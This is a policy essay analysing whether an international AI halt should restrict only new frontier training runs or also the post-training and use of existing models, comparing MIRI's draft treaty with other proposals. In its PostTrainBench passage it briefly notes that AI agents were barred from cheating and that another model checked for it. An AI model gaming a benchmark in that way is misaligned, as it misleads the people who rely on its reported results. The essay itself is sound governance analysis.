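# Whether an International AI Halt Should Also Restrict the Use and Fine-Tuning of Existing Frontier Models

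## The three things a halt can restrict

An international halt on frontier AI is a proposed agreement between governments to stop work that makes the most capable general-purpose AI models more capable, and to enforce that stop on every country and company. No such agreement exists. One detailed draft comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit whose members think that AI far beyond human ability would probably cause human extinction if built with present methods.

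Writing about a halt mostly concerns models that nobody has trained yet. But when a halt began, companies would already hold finished models, and the public would already have downloaded others. A company might want to fine-tune its best model, which means training it a little further, for example on a bank's documents so that it does the bank's work better. An agreement has to settle whether the company may do this, whether it may keep selling access to the model, and whether it may use ten thousand copies of it for AI research. The proposals differ on these questions.

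Even within MIRI, proposals for a halt differ on whether it would restrict the use of existing models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI team's research agenda from May 2025, defines a halt as a global moratorium on both the development and the deployment of frontier AI. Read literally, that would end sales of access to existing frontier models. The same team's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published six months later, aims to stop dangerous advances while letting people keep the AI applications they have.

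### How developers make and run a model

A frontier model is a neural network whose parameters, hundreds of billions of numbers or more, determine its output for any input. Training adjusts those numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, divides the process into stages, and a halt could intervene at several of them.

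In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any particular task.

Post-training then shapes the base model. A developer may fine-tune it on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of X-ray images, or use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters by rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones. Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Developers continue to fine-tune models after release, which keeps them up to date without a new pre-training run. Bengio and colleagues note that capabilities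 can accumulate over successive rounds. A ban on all further training would therefore interrupt routine updates to existing products as well as more ambitious training.

Inference means running a trained model without changing its parameters, for example to answer a user's question. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they have more computing power for those steps. Developers also build software around a model, known as scaffolding, that lets it plan, use tools and act on a computer. Extra computing power and scaffolding can each make an existing model more useful, or more dangerous, without further training.

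### Why scale separates training from use

The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP per second measures how fast a chip performs them. Nvidia's H100, the AI chip that MIRI's draft uses as its yardstick, is rated at 990 trillion FLOP per second, or about 10¹⁵.

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and running it takes two per parameter for every token it processes. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore need about 600 billion operations per token in training and 200 billion per token in use.

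- Pre-training on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 at full rated speed would need about 190 years.
- Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of 75 long books, takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is a millionth as much, and less than two hours of one H100's work. (In practice a developer would use several chips, because the model would not fit in the memory of one.)
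- An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, a fifth of a second.

Real frontier runs are much larger than the one in this example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, puts Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest training run in its published findings. Newer models may well have passed it, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 and which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares to a well-funded university lab's cluster, would need a thousand years for a run of Grok 4's size.

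No developer can wait that long. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, so a larger run needs more chips working in parallel. Finishing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in nine months takes about 21,000 H100s at full rated speed, or about twice as many at half that speed, which is closer to what real runs achieve. The chips also need very fast links because they constantly exchange results as they update one shared set of parameters. Inspectors can therefore look for the buildings, power lines and chip orders that large training runs require. Scher and colleagues base their case for verification on these physical requirements, since the chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development needs thousands of them.

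Fine-tuning can leave almost no such trace. According to Bengio and colleagues, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a capable Chinese model, reportedly cost about $10,000.

Post-training can account for a large share of training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models had until recently received about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Around September 2024, the techniques behind reasoning models made it possible to cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance, though the exact figure varies with the test. In Epoch's illustration, a developer using these techniques could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to match a model that had received $200 million and $2 million.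 Epoch also cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, and two such increases would close a hundredfold gap. Epoch expected that pace to last not much more than a year, because post-training would by then make up a large part of the whole budget.

"Further training of an existing model" therefore ranges from an afternoon's work on rented chips to a run comparable in scale to the original pre-training. A rule written for one end of that range may have little effect at the other.

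### The three capacities

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), of MIRI, write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that governments may need the capacity to restrict training, inference and post-training. This means being able, in practice, to impose a limit on each and check that people keep to it. A government might build all three capacities and use only one.

In this framework, which of the three restrictions matters depends on whether a dangerous model already exists. If nobody has trained one, halting training can prevent it from appearing, and people can keep using the models they have. If somebody has, a ban on new training runs comes too late for that model, so authorities would have to concentrate on inference, and limits on training would matter less. The paper gives misuse and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems as examples of what limits on inference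 might prevent. It gives no example for post-training, even though post-training can make a finished model dangerous.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement of November 2025 is stricter on this point. They argue that governments must control both inference and training once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm through inference or automate a substantial part of AI development. A model that automates AI development could speed the discovery of algorithms that need less hardware, and so undo limits on chips. Scher and colleagues concede that controls on inference would be more invasive than the controls they propose. The right scope for a halt therefore depends partly on the capabilities of the models available when it starts. A scope that was adequate in 2025 could be too narrow for a halt that begins several years later.

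The three categories also overlap. A company that sets its model to work on AI research is only using it, but that use may produce a better training method. Similarly, in distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so inference on one model supplies the training data for the next. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), a proposal to prevent AI that is at once autonomous, general and smarter than people, adds the compute of any fine-tuning to the original model's total and counts the teacher's training compute towards the distilled model's total. This would stop a developer from evading a compute ceiling by splitting one large run into several smaller ones.

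Barnett and colleagues do not say which of the three a halt should restrict. Their short workshop paper, presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2025, mostly lists 35 interventions and judges how far each of five plans would need them. The plans range from a moratorium on chip production to a "Last-minute Wake-up" after serious harm, and an appendix covers emergency shutdowns. MIRI calls the ideas "relatively nascent" on its page for the paper and offers them as a starting point.

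### How ready the tools are

The most useful part of the catalogue, for the question of scope, is its grading. Barnett and colleagues give each intervention a grade for technological readiness. "High" means that no technological hurdle stands in the way, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that not even a functional prototype exists and important aspects remain undefined. Fifteen of the 35 get a high grade, twelve a medium and eight a low. The ones that bear most directly on existing models, and on telling training from use, are these:

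| Intervention | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Set a limit on the FLOP in a training run | High |
| Controls at the data centre | Limit links between chips, classify workloads, install kill-switches | High |
| Structured access | Let only a limited set of users reach a model, under controls | High |
| Limits on open release | Keep high-risk models from public download | High |
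| Inference-only hardware | Provide chips that run models but cannot train them efficiently | Medium |
| Security for model weights | Protect a model's parameters from theft or leaks | Medium |
| Controls built into chips | Enforce or monitor rules of use through the hardware | Low |
| Limits on consumer hardware | Restrict sales of powerful home computers, perhaps monitor them | Low |
| Models that resist fine-tuning | Keep users from unlocking dangerous abilities by further training | Low |

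A high grade, which espionage also has, means less than it may seem to. For compute thresholds, it means that experts can specify a number and count compute towards it. Whether the number is right and whether rival states would respect it remain open questions. The grade for structured access has a similar limit. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can change who may use it and for what at any time, but it can't do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, once copies are in circulation.

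Large training is the easiest of the three to restrict, because the limit is simple to state and the activity needs a great many chips in one place or on fast links. Use is fairly easy to restrict while a few companies hold the models, and very hard once the models spread beyond them. Small-scale post-training is the hardest to restrict. Inspectors could watch for it in a monitored data centre, but fine-tuning does not need a large data centre. The only safeguard that would stay with a downloaded model is resistance to fine-tuning, which the paper grades low even though it cites two research attempts from 2024.

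Inference-only hardware, which could run models but not train them efficiently, would allow existing models to stay in service during a halt with much less concern about what else the chips were being used for. Limiting the links between chips is meant to achieve the same result with existing hardware, because training across many chips depends on fast connections. MIRI published a project on this method, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, in July 2026.

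Advocates of a halt disagree about how many of the three capacities it should restrict. The narrowest position would stop only new large training runs, so companies could go on selling, fine-tuning and using their finished models. MIRI's draft agreement would also cap the further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP, but would let them run under monitoring. A third position would limit use as well. Aguirre's worked example caps training at 10²⁷ FLOP and running a model at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s.

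## The case for stopping only new large training runs

The idea of stopping only the largest new training runs became widely known in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI labs to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

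The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said this was not "a pause on AI development in general", only a step back from the race to ever-larger models. It proposed that developers work instead on making existing systems more accurate, safe and interpretable, and said society could enjoy a long "AI summer" with the technology it already had.

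Stopping only new large training runs made sense if better models came from larger pre-training runs, as they mostly did in early 2023. Making an existing model more accurate looked like maintenance then, but since reasoning models arrived in late 2024, developers have gained a good deal of capability from such work.

### Later proposals

The letter set no numerical limit. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes one as part of a treaty for all UN member states. Developers could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. A model would count as more powerful if it had over 10¹² parameters, its training took over 10²⁵ FLOP, or its developers expected it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt. This version of the proposal, dated 9 October 2024, was still on PauseAI's website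 in May 2026.

PauseAI's proposal goes further than a training freeze. A new international agency would have to approve deployments, and developers could deploy a model only after testers had found no dangerous capabilities. The agency would also have to approve new training runs above a much lower size threshold, which PauseAI suggests setting at 1 billion parameters. In the longer term, PauseAI would consider limits on publishing "runtime" improvements, because these could change what people can do with existing models. The proposal does not specify whether products already on sale would need approval. This omission matters more now than in 2024 because today's frontier models are all much more powerful than GPT-4.

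*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which a government would have to pause work on a model only if AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, judged it too risky. The institutes would set a compute threshold. Developers above it would have to open their models to testers at intervals during development and pass separate audits of their security and management. Ideally the treaty would cover military models too, and it would make no exception for an international laboratory.

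Scholefield and colleagues do not specify a number for the compute threshold. They also let the institutes decide how to count compute, and experts disagree on whether post-training should count. If it did not, a developer could keep pre-training just under the threshold and then do a very large amount of reinforcement learning without being audited. The treaty's provisions all concern development, and none of them would take a finished model out of use.

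### Why draw the line at new runs

The best argument for this position is that it is relatively easy to enforce, because frontier runs are few and need so many chips. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that inspectors can find it, suppliers can refuse to provide it, and both can count it. PauseAI lists energy monitoring, data-centre inspections, chip tracking and incentives for whistleblowers among the ways to catch a forbidden run.

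But the argument weakens as the threshold falls. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in nine months takes only about 430 H100s at full rated speed, or 850 at half that speed. The lowest limit that Scholefield and colleagues found in earlier proposals is 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 can reach in twelve days.

Stopping only new large training runs would also cause the public little disruption. Hospitals, software firms and ordinary users would keep the tools they rely on, and companies could go on earning money from them. The main losses would be planned models that nobody has used yet. This matters because winning support for any treaty will be hard. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm.

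Finally, a government can prevent a training run but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Barnett and colleagues expect that regulating dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures and might not be possible. That is a strong reason to restrict training early, though it doesn't show that the models already in circulation are harmless.

Barnett and colleagues also sketch a plan, the Chip Production Moratorium, that could leave existing models alone without anyone having to check whether chips were being used for training. The world would stop making new AI chips. Production depends on a few dozen advanced factories, which are so large, costly and fragile that rival states could each verify that production had stopped, for example by satellite or by monitoring electricity use. As a last resort, one state might impose the moratorium alone.

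In their view, this could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without controls on existing chips or on research into better algorithms. But the plan depends on the hardware for dangerous AI not having been built yet. In mid-2025, they cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, each year of delay roughly triples the computing power that a moratorium would leave in place. Owners could also keep training on their existing chips, which are already enough for training runs the size of Grok 4's.

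### How far an existing model can improve

A freeze on large training runs would achieve much less if developers could make existing models far more capable without such runs. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the evidence at about the time of the first pause proposals. It covered ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, or having it make many attempts and choose the best.

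To compare these techniques, they estimated how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. If a model trained with C operations performs as well after enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with C′ operations, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning for such techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. In one case, researchers taught Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, using about 0.1% of the compute of its original training. It then beat GPT-3, which had received about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics.

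A gain of 5 is equivalent to roughly a year's growth in frontier training compute, but only on tasks where the technique helps. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and did not know how large the gain from combining techniques could be.

In 2023 such work took skilled people. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents can do it alone. In each run, an agent got a small open-weight base model with at most about 4 billion parameters, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100. It got no starter code or training data and had to choose its own methods. The rules barred it from training on the test questions or submitting a different model, and another AI model checked for cheating. Each agent faced all 28 combinations of four base models and seven tests, which ranged from mathematics and programming to health advice.

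| Who did the post-training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base models as supplied) | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, released September 2025 | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 23.2% |
| Locus with Claude Opus 5, August 2026 | 44.7% |
| The base models' own developers | 51.1% |

Clark reports the August result in *Import AI 468*. Locus, software from the startup Intology, turns a language model into a research agent. Opus 5 scored 34.1% without it. On a variant of the benchmark that allows more time and hardware, Locus used over 4,000 H100-hours and scored 51.6%, beating the human-made baseline.

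All of this would fall far below the limits in most proposals. Ten hours on one H100 is at most 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Even 4,000 hours is about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is roughly 1/700 of PauseAI's limit and well under the 10²³ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft.

Some of the rise came from easy gains. Base models often fail these tests because they don't answer in the required format, and Rank and colleagues raised the base models' average score to 18.1% without any training, by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. The agents also had to improve only one test score at a time. On a test of calling software functions, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's own version, which had to be good at many things. Agents have done less well at training models for broad competence. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from November, lists scores for one of the four base models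 of 36.5% when trained by the best general-purpose agent and 44.8% for the developer's version.

An agent that turns a base model into a useful assistant is repeating work that developers have already done on every finished frontier model. PostTrainBench is therefore better evidence that many more people will be able to do post-training than that post-training can make the best models much more capable.

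### Gains without any training

A better setup can raise a model's performance without changing its parameters. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which the player must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. A second setup, adapted to OpenAI's models, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. On that setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and the run cost less.

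ARC Prize's *Results* lists its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the same model on the standard setup. Outsiders can produce such gains too. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, got 99.95% from Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%.

Some of the difference comes from removing a limitation of the official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on that setup. The Decoder attributes the low score to the model losing its reasoning after each action, so the test understated what the model could already do. Tests at the start of a halt could similarly understate what existing models can do, and users could keep finding better setups without any training run for an inspector to detect.

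None of these results shows that an existing model could become ASI, which would have to be substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. ARC-AGI-3's puzzles have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and ARC Prize does not treat even a perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence.

### Whether the gains level off

Defenders of a training-only halt can reply that a fixed base model has only so much to give. The best evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to measure how a model's success rate R rises with training compute C. For a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, the results fit this curve:

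R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. If B is 1, ten times M yields 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times M yields 99%, so compute beyond that adds almost nothing.

However, better methods can raise the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 just by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, which supports the defenders' case because a freeze would stop developers from building larger models.

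*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives further support for stopping only new large training runs. The researchers pre-trained small models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The better a model predicted human moves after pre-training, the more puzzles it solved after a given amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. A language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. If this holds at the frontier, a freeze on pre-training would also limit what post-training could add. But the largest of these models had 1 billion parameters, and most runs stopped well before any plateau.

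Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at using those it has. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two mid-sized models on mathematics and measured how often they solved a problem on a single attempt and how often they solved it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training most often raised the first rate and lowered the second, so the trained model was more reliable but solved a narrower range of problems. But on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, one model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% in 1,024.

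The evidence for levelling off therefore applies to one model trained with one method on one set of problems. A halt might last for decades, and a freeze on large runs alone would leave researchers free to look for better methods using existing models.

Developers also had plenty of room to scale up their existing methods. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, so the reinforcement learning could have grown 27-fold before it matched the original run. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between two successive models, o1 and o3. A halt that counted only pre-training would permit this kind of scaling. To prevent it, advocates of the narrow position would have to count later training towards the limit as well, which would already restrict what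 companies may do with their existing models.

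## How MIRI's draft agreement treats existing models

MIRI's draft agreement (Scher et al.) restricts further training of existing models, with a lower limit than for training new ones. Article IV would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Developers would have to report smaller runs of either kind beforehand if they exceed 10²² FLOP, and wait for approval. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would administer these rules under a council that would at first consist of only the United States and China.

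| Size of the run | Pre-training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

Today's frontier models already far exceed these limits. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as the draft would allow for a new model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the draft, their owners could keep using all of them. During the halt, the most capable models would probably be models trained before it, and improving one of those would be the most promising way to get a better model.

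### What counts as post-training

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both qualify. Post-training covers any run that follows pre-training, as well as all training of models created before the agreement takes effect. Without the second part of that definition, a company could use another 9 × 10²³ FLOP to train an existing frontier model on raw text, call it pre-training, and stay within the limit for new models. Under the draft's definition, the same run would be nine times the post-training cap.

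Scher and colleagues base the cap on what governments can realistically control. Developers have released the parameters of many of these models, so nobody can stop people from using them, but the team considers it feasible to prevent large modifications.

By the rule of thumb for training compute, the owner of a model with 100 billion parameters could train it on up to about 17 billion tokens without approval, and up to about 170 billion with approval. A bank that fine-tunes such a model on 10 million tokens of its own documents would use less than a thousandth of the amount that needs approval. Switching to lower-precision arithmetic would not help a developer stay under the limits, because every operation counts at least once whatever its format.

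The cap is a fixed amount of compute, so relative to original training compute it is tightest for the largest models. It equals about 3% of DeepSeek-V3's original training compute but only 0.02% of Grok 4's. A fine-tuning run that used 1% of Grok 4's original compute, the upper end of what Davidson and colleagues found typical, would be fifty times the cap.

To get approval for a run between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, a developer would have to show the agency all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to agree in writing, so an American company might need a Chinese official's consent for a major update to its own product. The inspectors would check that the run used only techniques from an approved list, and the agency could pause it if the model began to show worrying abilities. The draft restricts what inspectors may do with the data they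 see, which could include medical records and trade secrets, but companies would probably still resist these requirements.

The three limits come from an earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The earlier draft defines post-training the same way, but its approval process is easier on developers because they could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked. Exemptions would need a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council, whereas under the November draft the agency's director could grant them unless the United States or China objected.

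MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion post to the November draft, presents the limits as best guesses. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence, so the team set the limits well below the existing frontier. It acknowledges that it is betting that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train one. A training run of that size would cost around a million dollars, so one at the post-training cap would cost about $100,000. The limits are also far below the thresholds in current law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶.

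### How people could keep using existing models

The draft lets people keep running existing models and relies mainly on supervising the chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to ship their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

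Article VII allows continuous monitoring at these sites. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras and measure power use, heat and network traffic. They could also require operators to declare what each chip was doing, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. The agency could limit the chips' processing speed, their memory bandwidth or the speed of the links between them to allow inference but not large-scale training.

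Reinforcement learning may blur this distinction, because much of its computation goes into having the model write answers for the algorithm to score, which looks like ordinary use. Limits on the links would be better at exposing a large pre-training run than at exposing reinforcement learning on an existing model, the activity the post-training cap is supposed to control.

If the agency decided it could not tell whether a site was complying, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Permission to run existing models therefore depends on how well the agency can monitor the site. Scher and colleagues think chips with secure built-in monitoring are probably two to five years away, so inspectors would need physical access until then. An operator that refused access could have to switch off its chips even if it had used them only to answer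 customers' questions.

Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips from members. They could still rent computing power in member countries, under the same monitoring, though the team suggests that members could end this access too. A country that withdrew would have to give up or disable its large clusters, and other members would certify that it could no longer deploy "systems above the Agreement thresholds". Read literally, that phrase covers every existing frontier model. This rule is much harsher than the one for members and gives a country that relies on these models a strong reason to stay.

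### Would the cap have stopped DeepSeek-R1?

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had made by post-training its general-purpose model V3, mostly with reinforcement learning. R1 was much better than V3 at mathematics and programming. A useful test of the cap is whether it would have allowed DeepSeek to make R1 if V3 had been an existing model under the agreement.

Scher and colleagues give totals of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. The difference, about 10²⁴ FLOP, is ten times the cap. But both totals are rounded, so the true difference could be much smaller.

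The 3.75% share that Khatri and colleagues report for R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, gives a lower estimate when applied to V3's total:

0.0375 × 3 × 10²⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

That is just over the cap, and within the rounding error of V3's total. R1 went through more training stages than R1-Zero, so it probably used more compute. On these figures, the upgrade used between one and ten times the permitted amount, so the draft would probably have prohibited it as a single run.

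The result could depend on how inspectors counted compute. DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages, and some or all of them might have fit under the cap if counted as separate runs. The draft also does not specify whether the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning counts as training compute. If it did not, the total would be considerably lower.

The same upgrade should also take less computation by now. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, and MIRI thinks newer data show a faster decline. At the threefold rate, training that took 10²⁴ FLOP in January 2025 would take about 10²³ two years later. The estimate is for training in general, so the rate for post-training may differ. Still, a cap that would have clearly blocked R1 when it came out might only just block the same upgrade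 in a halt that began in 2027.

### What sixteen chips can do

The other test is whether someone could break the cap without inspectors noticing. Sixteen H100s are the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles their rated speed, and achieve half of that speed in practice. The cluster then performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second:

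- It reaches 10²² FLOP, where the duty to report begins, in 7.3 days.
- It reaches 10²³ FLOP, the post-training cap, in about 73 days.
- It reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for new models, in two years.

MIRI regards the two-year figure as a safeguard because a run that long would be unprecedented and might be detected. Neither reason helps much with post-training, since the same cluster could reach the permitted limit in 73 days, an ordinary length for a training project. In a year, it could do five times the permitted amount.

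The limit on cluster size that makes it impractical to train new large models in secret therefore protects much less against fine-tuning old ones. On unmonitored chips, the cap would depend on people obeying the law, whistleblowers, and governments noticing who buys chips. MIRI concedes that clusters this small probably can't be monitored reliably. Clusters slightly above the limit would also be a problem at first. The draft sets a deadline of 120 days, but MIRI expects in the appendix that authorities will need up to two years to find every cluster of between 16 and 100 H100s. A cluster near the top of that range could reach the cap in about 12 days.

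Memory would limit a secret project more than computing speed would. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and common training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, so they could train a model with up to 80 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. The owner of a small cluster could compress a model that large and train only a small set of added parameters, which takes far less memory but also changes the model less. Smaller open-weight models would fit without these methods.

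Halving the permitted cluster to eight H100s, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible revision, would double the time to about 146 days. Governments would also have to find many more clusters, and the team already expects enforcement to be hard at that size.

### Gaps in the text

The articles contain no rule for adding up successive runs. Article IV applies its limits to "any training run" and "any post-training run", so a developer could finish one run just below the cap and start another from the resulting model. Inspectors could notice this and refuse approval if the runs were above 10²² FLOP. Developers don't have to report smaller runs, and eleven runs of slightly under 10²² FLOP would together exceed the cap.

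The agency might treat such a chain as a single process, and Article VIII restricts research into training methods designed to evade the limits. But a clear rule would be easier to enforce. SB 53 and Aguirre's proposal both count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total training compute. MIRI could adopt the same rule by applying the cap to all the training a model has received since the agreement took effect.

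Article XIII has a different weakness. It lets the agency test models from declared training or post-training and use the results to revise the limits. This power doesn't cover old models that nobody has trained further, or those that their owners have fine-tuned with less than 10²² FLOP. Yet Scher and colleagues mention in their notes that someone might discover a way of prompting an old model that greatly improves its score on an important test. They want the agency to track such discoveries, but the article gives it no right to demand access to the model.

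The agency would have no direct way to withdraw an old model, even if it learned that the model was dangerous. The director could make emergency changes to the compute limits, the permitted cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research, but none of these covers the use of a particular model. The council could amend the agreement if the United States and China both agreed. The draft omits a power to withdraw models because the team judged, as of August 2025, that running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer.

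The rules on improving a model without training it are also unclear. The draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" leaves out techniques that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. Writing a better prompt, or better software around a model, is not a training run and needs no approval. However, Scher and colleagues write in their notes on Article VIII that the research ban would have to cover advances in inference algorithms. The article itself lists improvements to training methods and does not mention inference, though its list is not exhaustive.

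The setup that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 falls in this gap, because a company might call it a product feature and a regulator might call it restricted research. The agency's research division would have to decide. Members of the MIRI team have acknowledged that they do not yet have good answers about the details of this article.

### The objection from supporters of Plan A

Some people who also want governments to slow AI down think MIRI's draft would hold back the research needed to make AI safe. Many of them favour a plan from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the group's July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, known as Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

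Plan A and MIRI's draft treat existing models similarly at first. During Plan A's pause, companies could keep running existing models for customers and for safety work, according to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. The plans diverge when training resumes. *A short summary of AI 2040* explains that Plan A would let companies build more capable models if they published their algorithms and gave others access to the models. AI would then help with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

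Supporters of this approach argue that alignment research needs more than time. It also needs computing power, money, talented researchers and capable models, which serve both as assistants and as subjects for experiments. They think ten years with strong models to study might achieve more than thirty years without them. They accept that a halt might have to last for decades but don't think anyone can know this in advance. They also worry that an agreement could collapse before the research was finished, as often happened when they war-gamed such scenarios. In that case, a halt that had slowed safety research would have wasted much of the time it provided.

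Defenders of MIRI's draft reply that the agreement already allows for large safety experiments. Article IV lets the agency exempt activities such as safety evaluations from the training limits, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. If a government's safety researchers could show an independent panel that they could not proceed without more computing power, the agency could provide it. It could also relax the limits once developers had produced convincing evidence of safety. Critics answer that the world would then be following Plan A anyway, after a slower start. The two plans differ partly in emphasis, since MIRI's draft treats large experiments as exceptions and Plan A is built around them.

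The draft allows more safety research on existing models than the objection suggests. Researchers could run these models, test them and study their internal workings, none of which requires training. They could also fine-tune a model with 100 billion parameters on up to 17 billion tokens without approval, which is ample for many experiments. But they could not do reinforcement learning at the scale needed to produce a new reasoning model, or study models more capable than today's, which may fail in different ways.

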